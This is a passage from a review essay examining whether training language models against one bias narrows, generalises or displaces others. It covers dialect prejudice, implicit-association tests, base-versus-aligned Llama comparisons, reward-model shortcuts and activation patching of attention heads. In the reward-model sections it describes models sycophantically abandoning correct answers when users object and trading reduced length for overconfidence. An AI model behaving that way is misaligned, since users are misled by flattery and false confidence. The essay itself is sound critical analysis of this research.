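| Overt (asked about Black people) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
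| Covert (judging from dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more favourable, which widened the gap between overt and covert associations from 1.37 to 2.08. The covert stereotypes in GPT-3.5 were slightly stronger and slightly less unfavourable, but neither difference was significant. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their own comparison does not establish this. Narrow learning predicts no change in the covert stereotypes, and the researchers suggest that they persisted because common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

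This evidence about training is suggestive but not conclusive, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are commercial models that may differ in more than human feedback. The models in the study are also old. The newest, GPT-4, dates from 2023.

### Dialect in newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the Standard American English version almost always scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones.

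Kondapally and colleagues measured the size of the gap by dividing the average difference between paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap for how articulate a tweet seemed was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while for determination it was under 0.2. Some of this may not be prejudice, because the models were rating the text and not its author, and a rater could rate a tweet as less articulate because of its spelling. That explanation is less convincing for ratings of laziness or stupidity.

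The bias generally increased when the models were given both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3 the gaps grew by 52% on average, and they were large for every trait except determination. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates. But side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias in the other Llama models the researchers tried.

Kondapally and colleagues also tested prompts that name the dialect. Naming it reduced the bias somewhat in two of the three models when they rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side ratings it made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Hofmann and colleagues had found much less prejudice when race was explicit, whereas Kondapally and colleagues conclude that alignment has not solved overt bias either. But the two studies tested different things. Kondapally and colleagues labeled a tweet as written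 in a certain dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people. A model could have learned to avoid insulting a racial group without learning anything about how to rate a tweet with that label, so the effect of training may be even narrower.

In a small experiment in the same study, the researchers used separate ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the Standard American English version. Afterward, the gap between the dialects shrank for about half of the traits in separate ratings. In side-by-side ratings, which the training had not used, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

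The training worked poorly even on the question layout it used, so there was little improvement to carry over to another layout. This weakens what would otherwise be a very clear example of narrow learning, since the feature was the same in training and testing and only the layout changed. The paper is also inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence, sophistication and articulation among the successes, but according to its results section, the gaps for all three grew in separate ratings.

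Dialect can also change whether a model answers. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to continue sentence openings from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as a Black male sales executive. In others the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

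The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in dialect, they almost never refused. These answers were closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías infer that safety training made the models react to explicit identity words but not to other signs of the same identity.

That would fit the narrow view, but the evidence for it is weak. Each dialect had only one sentence, and the one for African American English starts with "Yo" and asks for a "quick lil'" response. The Standard American English sentence was less casual, so the models may have been responding to informality. The result also shows that these models never learned to ignore stated race. They became more cautious when race was mentioned, which can look like fairness on a test that counts offensive answers, but a model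 that ignored race would refuse at the same rate whoever the user claimed to be.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Dialect is one way to test for a bias without naming the group. Another is to adapt psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words. Someone who pairs men with careers and women with families faster than the reverse may hold a stereotype that they would reject if asked. Psychologists call the attitudes that people report explicit and the ones that this test measures implicit.

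*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests for implicit bias by giving a model a list of words and having it write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. In one example, GPT-4 labelled fourteen school subjects "girl" or "boy". It used "girl" seven times, five of them for arts and humanities subjects, and "boy" seven times, five of them for sciences. The score adds the share of "girl" labels given to arts and humanities to the share of "boy" labels given to sciences, then subtracts one, giving 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one.

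GPT-4 had done very well on established tests. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. But when Bai and colleagues asked it to label sixteen words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black". They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and on average found an association in the expected direction for 19 of them.

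These results show that a model can pass one kind of test and fail another, which is a reason to be careful about relying on BBQ. They don't show what training did, because the study has no measurements from before training, when the associations might have been stronger or weaker.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of labels. The racial associations were strongest for the words "black" and "dark", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. "Black" is also a colour that English speakers have long linked with mourning and bad luck, so some of what the test measures may have little to do with people.

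### The same model before and after alignment

The best causal evidence comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compares the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both versions learned from the same original text, so any difference between them is due to the later training.

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, each with an implicit and an explicit version. In the implicit version, the model sees two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and has to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. In the explicit version, it sees the same words and rates how much it agrees that black is more related to one and white to the other. An unbiased model should almost never agree with a stereotype in the explicit version. In the implicit version, it should pair "black" with the negative word half the time, because it has to choose one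 of the two.

| | Unbiased | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype (%) | 0 | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word (%) | 50 | 64.1 | 91.4 |

Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.1 percentage points and raised implicit bias from 14.1 to 41.4, measured from each test's neutral point. The raw post-alignment figures of 8.1% and 91.4% exaggerate the contrast a little because the neutral points differ.

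To explain this, Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model stops treating "black" and "white" as words about race unless the context makes race plain. Alignment has taught it to avoid racial stereotypes, but only when it represents the subject as race. In a bare list of words it represents "black" as a colour, so the alignment training does not suppress the association.

Two variations on the test support this account. With an instruction to treat black and white purely as colours, the aligned model's figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without it. With names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of the two words, the figure fell to 38.5%. That is below 50%, so the model leaned slightly against the stereotype.

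They also used activation patching on a smaller pair of models, Llama 3 8B. They recorded the model's internal activations for "black" or "white" during the word task, inserted them into a second prompt that asked whether a term referred to race or colour, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the table, a positive score means a shift towards colour and a negative one a shift towards race.

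| Source of the activations | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in the word task | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racially coded names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model barely distinguished the three cases, but the aligned model distinguished them sharply and represented the ambiguous words almost exactly like colours.

If a failure to represent race causes the bias, making the model represent race should reduce it. Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the aligned 8B model did the word task. The share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which a statement about race follows an ambiguous use of "black" and "white", and the share fell to 42.4%. The largest reductions came from changes to the early layers.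 Fine-tuning those layers also reduced the model's biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%.

The first of these interventions is the cleaner test, because it changes only how the model represents two words. The fine-tuning examples also contain claims about discrimination, such as that Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement. Training on them teaches the model to discuss discrimination as well as to recognise race, and either could explain the drop. Some versions of the fine-tuned model also gave no clear answer to about 17% of explicit questions, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning.

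The aligned 8B model is also poorly suited to finding the cause, because it agreed with stereotypes in 61.1% of explicit prompts. It therefore lacked the combination of low explicit and high implicit bias that the researchers set out to explain. The same mechanism may operate in the 70B model, but they did not run the patching or the fine-tuning on it.

The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could also have a simpler explanation. Base models are poor at following instructions, so their answers to a word-sorting task will be partly random, which pulls the figure towards 50%. Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid stereotypes, so an association that was there all along could look stronger afterwards because the model now does the task consistently. Comparing the two versions shows the combined effect of all the later training and cannot separate the effect of learning to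 follow instructions from that of learning to avoid stereotypes.

It is also debatable whether the 91.4% measures racial bias at all. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it is much less useful for predicting how a model will treat job applicants. Applications signal race through names, places and clubs, and the bias disappeared when names made race plain. If alignment is the reason, the restraint it trained carried over from explicit questions to a quite different task, which counts in favour of transfer.

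Even allowing for these objections, a model can have a restraint that works well when it recognises the subject and has no effect otherwise. This gives the narrow view a mechanism and suggests that failures will occur when a feature takes a form the model doesn't connect with the subject of its training.

A second before-and-after comparison, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found no increase in implicit bias. It measured implicit bias by asking models to fill the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad" from a list that mixed stereotypically White and Black names. It then measured explicit bias by showing the model the completed stereotype, with the groups named, and asking whether it agreed. In the Llama family, alignment greatly reduced agreement with the stereotypes but left the implicit score roughly stable. Increasing model size or training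 data reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias, consistent with what Hofmann and colleagues found for model size.

The implicit score may not have risen here because names have no second meaning as colours. In all three comparisons of models before and after alignment, explicit bias fell a long way but implicit or covert bias did not, as we would expect if the learning were narrow.

### Seven tasks and nine kinds of bias

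If developers fix what critics measure, models should be worst on the biases few people measure. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1. They used seven tasks to cover nine kinds of bias. The tasks ranged from openly choosing between two people to filling in blanks and continuing stories.

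Kumar and colleagues open with an example about caste. A model declines to choose when asked whether a Brahmin (a member of a high caste) or a Chamar (a member of a low one) should lead a temple committee, but it picks the Brahmin when asked to fill the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". They conclude that alignment has redirected the bias without removing it.

Their main measure is the share of prompts, excluding refusals, on which a model makes the stereotyped choice. For each kind of bias, the table shows this score, averaged over models and tasks, and the number of published benchmarks they list. The last column shows how often models refused to attach a negative description to a group in the fill-in-the-blank task.

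| Kind of bias | Benchmarks | Stereotype score | Refusals, negative descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8 | .654 | 3.7 |
| Race | 7 | .606 | 13.6 |
| Religion | 4 | .581 | 9.6 |
| Political party | 2 | .838 | 13.5 |
| Social class | 2 | .758 | 1.3 |
| Health | 2 | .724 | 9.4 |
| Caste | 1 | .727 | 8.7 |
| Accent | 1 | .711 | 1.7 |
| Country | 1 | .650 | 5.7 |

Kumar and colleagues say that models score higher on biases with fewer benchmarks. This is right as a comparison of two groups. The six kinds of bias with one or two benchmarks average .735, the three with four or more average .614, and all seven models score higher on average on the first group.

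The relationship is much weaker across the nine kinds taken individually, with a rank correlation of about −0.36 between the number of benchmarks and the score. With only nine points, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time. Gender has eight benchmarks and country has one, yet their scores are almost identical. Among the less-studied kinds, the pattern reverses, and those with two benchmarks average .773 compared with .696 for those with one.

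Some models invert the ranking, although the paper states that none do. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored .784 on race and .725 on caste, although race has seven benchmarks and caste has one. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher on gender than on caste.

The scores may not be comparable across kinds of bias. The highest score is for political parties, where the expected answer is sometimes correct. For example, a model that links a party with nationalism may be reporting the party's platform. Kumar and colleagues accept that they cannot show benchmarks cause lower scores, and they mention Western training data as another possible explanation. All of them work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor with a commercial interest in concluding that standard tests miss problems.

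Their other main claim is that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. The averages for individual models don't support this. Four of the seven showed more stereotyping on the explicit tasks, including GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged .848 on those and .471 on the implicit ones. It made the stereotyped choice every time it was asked which of two people should get a role or resource, but scored only .574 on sentence completion, an implicit task.

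Refusals explain part of this. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision questions but only 1.6% of the sentence completions, so its training evidently made it decline the explicit task more often. When it did answer the decision questions, its answers were highly stereotyped. This is narrow learning, but it differs from the pattern in the paper's summary, in which bias disappears from obvious tests and remains in subtle ones.

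The results also varied widely among the implicit tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored .996 on filling in blanks and .070 on a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which it wrote profiles of two people and assigned them to a higher and a lower role. The prompt for the second task included an instruction to go by "common societal perceptions". Whether a task is explicit or implicit therefore predicts little about this model's score, and the wording of the individual task seems to matter more.

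Refusal rates for positive and negative descriptions are better evidence for the narrow view. Models refused to attach negative descriptions to racial groups 13.6% of the time and positive ones 3.4% of the time. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they nearly always made the stereotyped choice in both cases. Calling the Brahmin pure and calling the Chamar polluted express the same hierarchy, but only the second is an obvious insult. Training that penalises insults would produce this pattern. The difference is modest in absolute terms, since the models answered most of the negative prompts too.

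### Associations and decisions

Defenders of general transfer can reply that a model's word associations are a poor guide to what it will do. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) divide bias tests into word association, text generation and decision-making, and observe that a model's associations often differ from its behaviour in practice.

Bai and colleagues disagree. They built a second set of tests in which the model makes a choice, and found that their association scores predicted those choices better than an older method based on the numerical representations of words did. In one test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a White and a Black job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often.

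These decisions closely resemble the association test, however. The researchers tailored each one to a stereotype they had already measured, made it a choice between two people and kept it from looking sensitive. The model also had to invent the candidates, so it had no fixed qualifications to weigh. Even so, the bias in decisions was weaker than the bias in associations. Larger models had stronger associations but no more bias in their decisions, which is hard to explain if the associations drive that bias.

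The dialect studies are less open to this objection, because Hofmann and colleagues measured decisions as well as adjectives. But they gave the model only a single text for each defendant or job-seeker, and Kondapally and colleagues warn that their own ratings do not translate directly into real outcomes. Realistic hiring prompts include much more information, such as a work history, which could reduce the effect of dialect.

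The other reply is that these studies use dialect, word lists and names, which are mostly new signs of race and gender. Those are the features developers have worked on hardest. A failure on these tests shows that a model can ignore stated race and still respond to other signs of race. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model trained to ignore race, or a user's hints, will also ignore a famous employer.

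The experiments on hints suggest that a model that fails with a new form of the same feature won't necessarily fail with an entirely new feature. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, the black square lost more of its influence than the planted wrong answer did, even though the planted answer was much closer to the trained cue.

Kumar and colleagues tested features other than race and gender, such as caste and accent, but nobody outside the companies knows which of these the models' training covered. Most of the evidence for narrow learning has the same problem. Hofmann, Sun and Zhao and their colleagues compared models before and after alignment without knowing which examples the alignment used. A decisive experiment would train one model against stereotypes about stated race, using a known set of examples that contains no dialect, and give another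 model the same amount of unrelated training. It would then compare how the two models treat dialect.

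## The case that reducing one bias increases others

The displacement view predicts that training against one bias will strengthen others, whereas if learning is narrow, the others should stay about as strong as before. Chand and colleagues call displacement "no free lunch", after a 1997 theorem that an optimisation algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. The theorem isn't about bias, so the case for displacement has to depend on how models work.

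Chand and colleagues argue that a model doesn't represent gender, race and religion separately, because the text it learned from discusses them together, so an edit aimed at gender will also disturb what the model has learned about religion. Another argument is that a model trained on raters' preferences can replace one bias with another. If raters like answers that are long, confident and agreeable, a model that is no longer rewarded for length can still be rewarded for sounding confident.

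The argument from rewards has a precedent in work on image classifiers, which often rely on several shortcuts at once. A classifier might recognise a type of car partly by the street behind it and other objects in the picture. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reported that suppressing one shortcut made classifiers rely more on others.

Entanglement alone implies that other biases will change, but not that they will get worse. If a model represents gender and race in overlapping ways, removing one may remove part of the other, and both biases could fall. That may be why racial bias fell when Berg and colleagues trained CLIP against gender bias alone. Some increases in bias aren't displacement, because they involve the same feature in another form. For example, Sun and colleagues found that implicit racial bias rose after alignment.

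To support the claim that reducing one bias increases others, a study has to show that the targeted bias fell and another rose. It also has to rule out general damage to the model, since a model that has become worse at language may score worse on any test.

### A reward model with two shortcuts

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as a human rater would. Suppose the reward is simply

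reward = length + confidence,

with both features measured in standard deviations from the original model's average. Neither makes an answer more accurate. Training pushes the language model towards higher rewards, while a separate penalty keeps it close to the original.

The result depends on ρ, the correlation between length and confidence in the original model's responses. If both features are normally distributed and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1, training raises average length and average confidence to 1 + ρ each. If the developer subtracts a length penalty that exactly cancels the reward for length, average length becomes ρ and average confidence becomes 1.

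| ρ | Length, without and with the length penalty | Confidence, without and with the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

In the top row, longer answers tend to hedge more, so rewarding length encouraged some hedging and kept confidence down. The length penalty removes this effect, and confidence rises. In the bottom row, longer answers tend to sound surer, so the penalty reduces both length and confidence. The reward for confidence is the same in all three rows, with or without the penalty.

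The example simplifies a derivation in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). In the general version, removing a length reward of weight a changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Confidence rises only if ρ is negative. By the same reasoning, if the original model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, removing the length reward makes the trained model less accurate.

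They define bias substitution as a change, in either direction, in some other irrelevant feature without any improvement in true quality. The bottom row of the table would therefore qualify if accuracy stayed the same, even though confidence fell back towards its original level. The derivation shows that correcting one feature will usually change any feature correlated with it, but it doesn't show that the other biases will get worse.

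Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can't always detect substitution by scoring a fixed set of test responses. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same and changes only the language model that the developer then trains. Depending on that model, the outcome can be a clean success, an improvement with side effects, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. As the example above shows, the outcome depends on the value of ρ in the language model's own responses, which may differ from its value in the test responses. The developer therefore has to train with the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among the model's responses, and then measure confidence and other features in the results. The proof doesn't establish how often substitution happens.

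### Penalising length in practice

To test whether reducing one bias increases others in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran training four times at each setting. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its own answer was right.

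| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Accuracy, open-ended trivia (%) | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (%) | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects (%) | 58 | 65 | 60 |

At the highest length penalty, confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell, both by statistically significant amounts. Training without the penalty left both almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right.

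Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. But the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy. Perhaps the model answers worse when it has to be brief, which would be overcorrection with a small rise in confidence. The runs also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52% at the highest penalty.

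The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They expected it to, because reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores and a length penalty discourages hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that hedged answers get lower scores. It tested five reward models, including the one from this experiment, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

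Lamparth and colleagues also had reason to expect sycophancy to increase. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. By the paper's formula, a penalty on length should make models like these take the user's side more often. In the training experiment, however, the rate at which the model gave up right answers did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because giving up right answers is a different kind of sycophancy and the model was already prone to it.

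A second experiment mainly shows why the choice of test matters. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Because the correction failed to remove the bias it targeted, the result is not an example of one bias displacing another.

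They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, and none of the 30 came with the measurements needed to show that it had removed the bias without increasing another. The published record therefore can't establish how common such increases are.

### Persistent biases in reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues mostly measured whether biases persist, although the title suggests that one bias replaces another. They found that current reward models still had biases involving length, hedging, sycophancy and the position of an answer in a list. They suggest that fixing a bias toward one feature tends to redirect it to another, because the features are correlated with each other and with quality, and they cite *Reward Bias Substitution* for this. They tested how each fix affected its target bias and general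 accuracy, but not whether it strengthened other biases. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so the two are not independent support for the idea.

They did find overcorrection, in which a bias toward longer answers became a bias toward shorter ones. They gave each reward model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct answer that was either short (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were less likely to choose it when it was padded.

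Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separated long answers from short ones, much as Chand and colleagues do in language models. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced the biases involving hedging and, in most of the models, position. Making all three changes together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

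Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to agree with users, whether the users were right or wrong. This is a loss of selectivity, the ability to resist a cue when it is wrong while still using it when it is right, rather than an increase in another bias.

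### 160 attempts to remove a stereotype

Chand and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether reducing one social bias increases others. They applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with between one and seven billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 interventions. They scored each intervention on all four categories of StereoSet, which gives 160 results for targeted categories and 480 for untargeted ones.

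The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of interventions, and the other scores worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. These figures suggest that debiasing is more likely to harm another score than to improve the targeted one, but the paper does not report how often untargeted scores improved significantly, so the net effect on them is unclear.

The score is also a problem, because it combines bias with coherence. If S is the stereotype score (ideally 50) and C is coherence, StereoSet's measure of how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, the combined score is

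C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

Suppose a model starts with C = 90 and S = 60, for a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an intervention changes these to C = 80 and S = 58, the model is less biased, but its combined score falls to 80 × 42/50 = 67.2.

Something similar probably happened often. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller ones generally lost more. The results for profession also look more like general damage than displacement. The combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when profession was the target and by 3.20 when race was. If bias were moving from one category to another, the score should have risen in the first case and fallen in the second.

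The stereotype score alone shows more clearly whether each technique worked. It fell for the targeted category in 72.5% of runs with BiasEdit, which had trained on StereoSet items. It fell in 45.0% of runs with an anti-bias instruction, 42.5% when the researchers removed a bias direction from five layers, and 35.0% when they removed it from one. In total, it fell in 78 of 160 runs, about as many as expected if the interventions shifted scores at random. Even that total is generous, because Chand and colleagues counted any fall as a success. A drop from 52 to 40 would count, although it leaves the model further from 50.

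Most interventions therefore failed to reduce the stereotyping they targeted, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when debiasing succeeds. The relevant runs are those where the targeted stereotype score fell. A scatter plot in the paper shows that stereotyping increased elsewhere in many of these runs and decreased elsewhere in some, but Chand and colleagues don't report the counts.

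The largest side effects, both good and bad, were on religion. Chand and colleagues take this as a sign that religion is highly entangled with the other categories, but they also mention that the small number of religion items in their test could explain it. The test had only 78, compared with 976 on race, so a change on one item moves the religion score by 1.3 points. The three largest beneficial side effects all came from BiasEdit. Coherence fell by more than 20% in one of them, so that apparent improvement may reflect a broken model, but coherence rose in the other two.

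The experiments lacked a control, such as removing a random direction from the same layers, so we cannot separate the effect of targeting a bias from the effect of disturbing the model at all. Three of the four techniques also involve no training, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when a model is trained to ignore a feature.

### Training on gender alone

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained their models, and the training worked. They were following up on research in conventional machine learning by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in an average of 57.5% of scenarios.

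They started with three models from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ. They made two training pairs from each question by matching the right answer with each of the two wrong ones. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model. Then they tested the models on new gender questions and on nine attributes not in the training data, counting transgender identity separately.

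Overall accuracy rose on all nine attributes in all three models, by an average of 13.0 percentage points for Mistral, 5.9 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. The results were different on the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown". The table gives the change in accuracy on these questions, in percentage points, for gender and five of the nine attributes.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
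|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained, new questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

(The published fall for Qwen on sexual orientation is 2.1 points, but this conflicts with its overall score, which implies a fall of about 0.2.)

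The clearest harm is on physical appearance, where accuracy fell significantly in every model. In Llama, it dropped from 57.6% to 43.3%. The evidence is much weaker for sexual orientation and disability, the other two attributes that Paraschou and colleagues emphasise. Accuracy on each fell significantly only in Llama, and accuracy on disability rose significantly in the other two models.

The study's main message is a warning about spillover, but most of its results support beneficial transfer. Across nine attributes and three models, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose significantly in 14 of 27 comparisons, fell significantly in five, and showed no clear change in the other eight. Accuracy on race questions improved in every model, although no training question targeted race. On the disambiguated questions, accuracy rose significantly in all 27 comparisons.

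It also isn't certain that the models became more prejudiced about appearance. Paraschou and colleagues report accuracy, not BBQ's bias scores, and a model gets an ambiguous question wrong by naming either person, whether or not the choice fits the stereotype. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance fell by 14.3 points, but its accuracy on disambiguated ones rose by 20.3. It may have become more likely to name someone, which would raise accuracy only when the question gives enough evidence to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama improved on both kinds of question about race.

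The gains also warrant some caution because all the training and test questions came from BBQ. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate learning about bias from learning the format. Training on BBQ-style questions unrelated to social groups would have shown how much of the change, good or bad, came from the content about gender.

### When side effects were harmful, absent or beneficial

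Two of the harmful side effects in these studies have explanations that don't involve bias moving from one feature to another. When Chand and colleagues' edits made a model less coherent, its combined scores could fall in every category at once. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the model got worse at answering trivia questions, which accounts for most of its overconfidence. The fall in accuracy on physical appearance is harder to explain this way, since it occurred in three models whose training had otherwise gone well. But without bias scores, the fall may reflect a change in when the models answer rather than in whom they stereotype.

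Side effects were small or absent when the intervention was precise. Fein and colleagues removed three biases from their reward models, and average accuracy fell by less than one point. The length penalty left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged and had no clear effect on the model's tendency to give way when a user objected.

The benefits were most consistent when the same behaviour was right for both the trained and the untrained attribute. A model that learns to answer "unknown" when a question about a man and a woman lacks evidence can do the same when the question is about race. Learning to use evidence when a question provides it helped with every attribute.

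A developer can predict the direction of a side effect by measuring, before training, which features go together in a model's answers. If the model's long answers tend to hedge, removing a reward for length should make it sound more confident. The opposite should happen if its long answers tend to sound sure. Nobody has yet tested such predictions across a range of social biases, and all the models that these researchers edited or trained had eight billion parameters or fewer.

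## Whether different irrelevant features act through the same mechanism

The three views of training differ partly in their assumptions about what happens inside a model. Suppose a user's hint and a planted mistake influence the answer through the same few components. Training that weakens those components should make the model less sensitive to both, even if the training examples contain only hints. But if hints and dialect work through separate components, training against hints should leave the effect of dialect unchanged.

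Shared components make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. Training might act only at an earlier stage, where the model detects the wording of a hint, and leave every other cue as influential as before. Even if training does affect other biases, it could make them worse, as predicted by the displacement view, which also assumes overlapping representations.

### Tracing a cue through a model

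A language model splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. At the token where it is working, a head computes a query q, and for that token and every earlier one a key k and a value v. It gives token j the weight

a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/√d),

where d is the length of each key, and takes the weighted average of the values, Σ a_j v_j. The weights add up to one, so a head that puts most of its weight on one token mostly copies information from there. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

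*Many Biases, One Circuit* looked for the heads through which cues change answers. The researchers paired multiple-choice questions with versions that added a cue towards a wrong option. They used four of the cue types that Chua and colleagues had tested: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about one option, and a worked example with a wrong answer (here, to the same question). In this study, a flip is a switch from the right answer to the cued one.

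To find out which heads cause the flips, they used activation patching, as Sun and colleagues did, but on one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the question without the cue, and save one head's output at the last token, where the answer begins.
2. Run the model on the question with the cue, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Check whether the right answer returns.

If it does, the head was carrying some of the cue's influence. The researchers ranked heads by how many flips each one reversed alone, then patched the top eight together on other flips. (In Llama, a fifth of the test flips had also helped to choose the heads.)

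They also call a head a reader if its largest attention weight from the last token usually falls on the letter of the cued option. They call a head a writer if its largest weight usually falls elsewhere but patching it reverses many flips. On this account, readers pick up the cued letter and writers pass it on to the answer.

The evidence for these two roles is weaker than the evidence from patching. A head may attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it. Even without a cue, readers attended most to a wrong letter 22% to 47% of the time when the model then chose that letter, compared with 4% when it answered correctly. The researchers traced the path from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Holding the writers fixed in that model also blocked most of the effect of three random heads from the same layers as the readers, so the path is not specific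 to the readers.

### Eight heads and four types of cue

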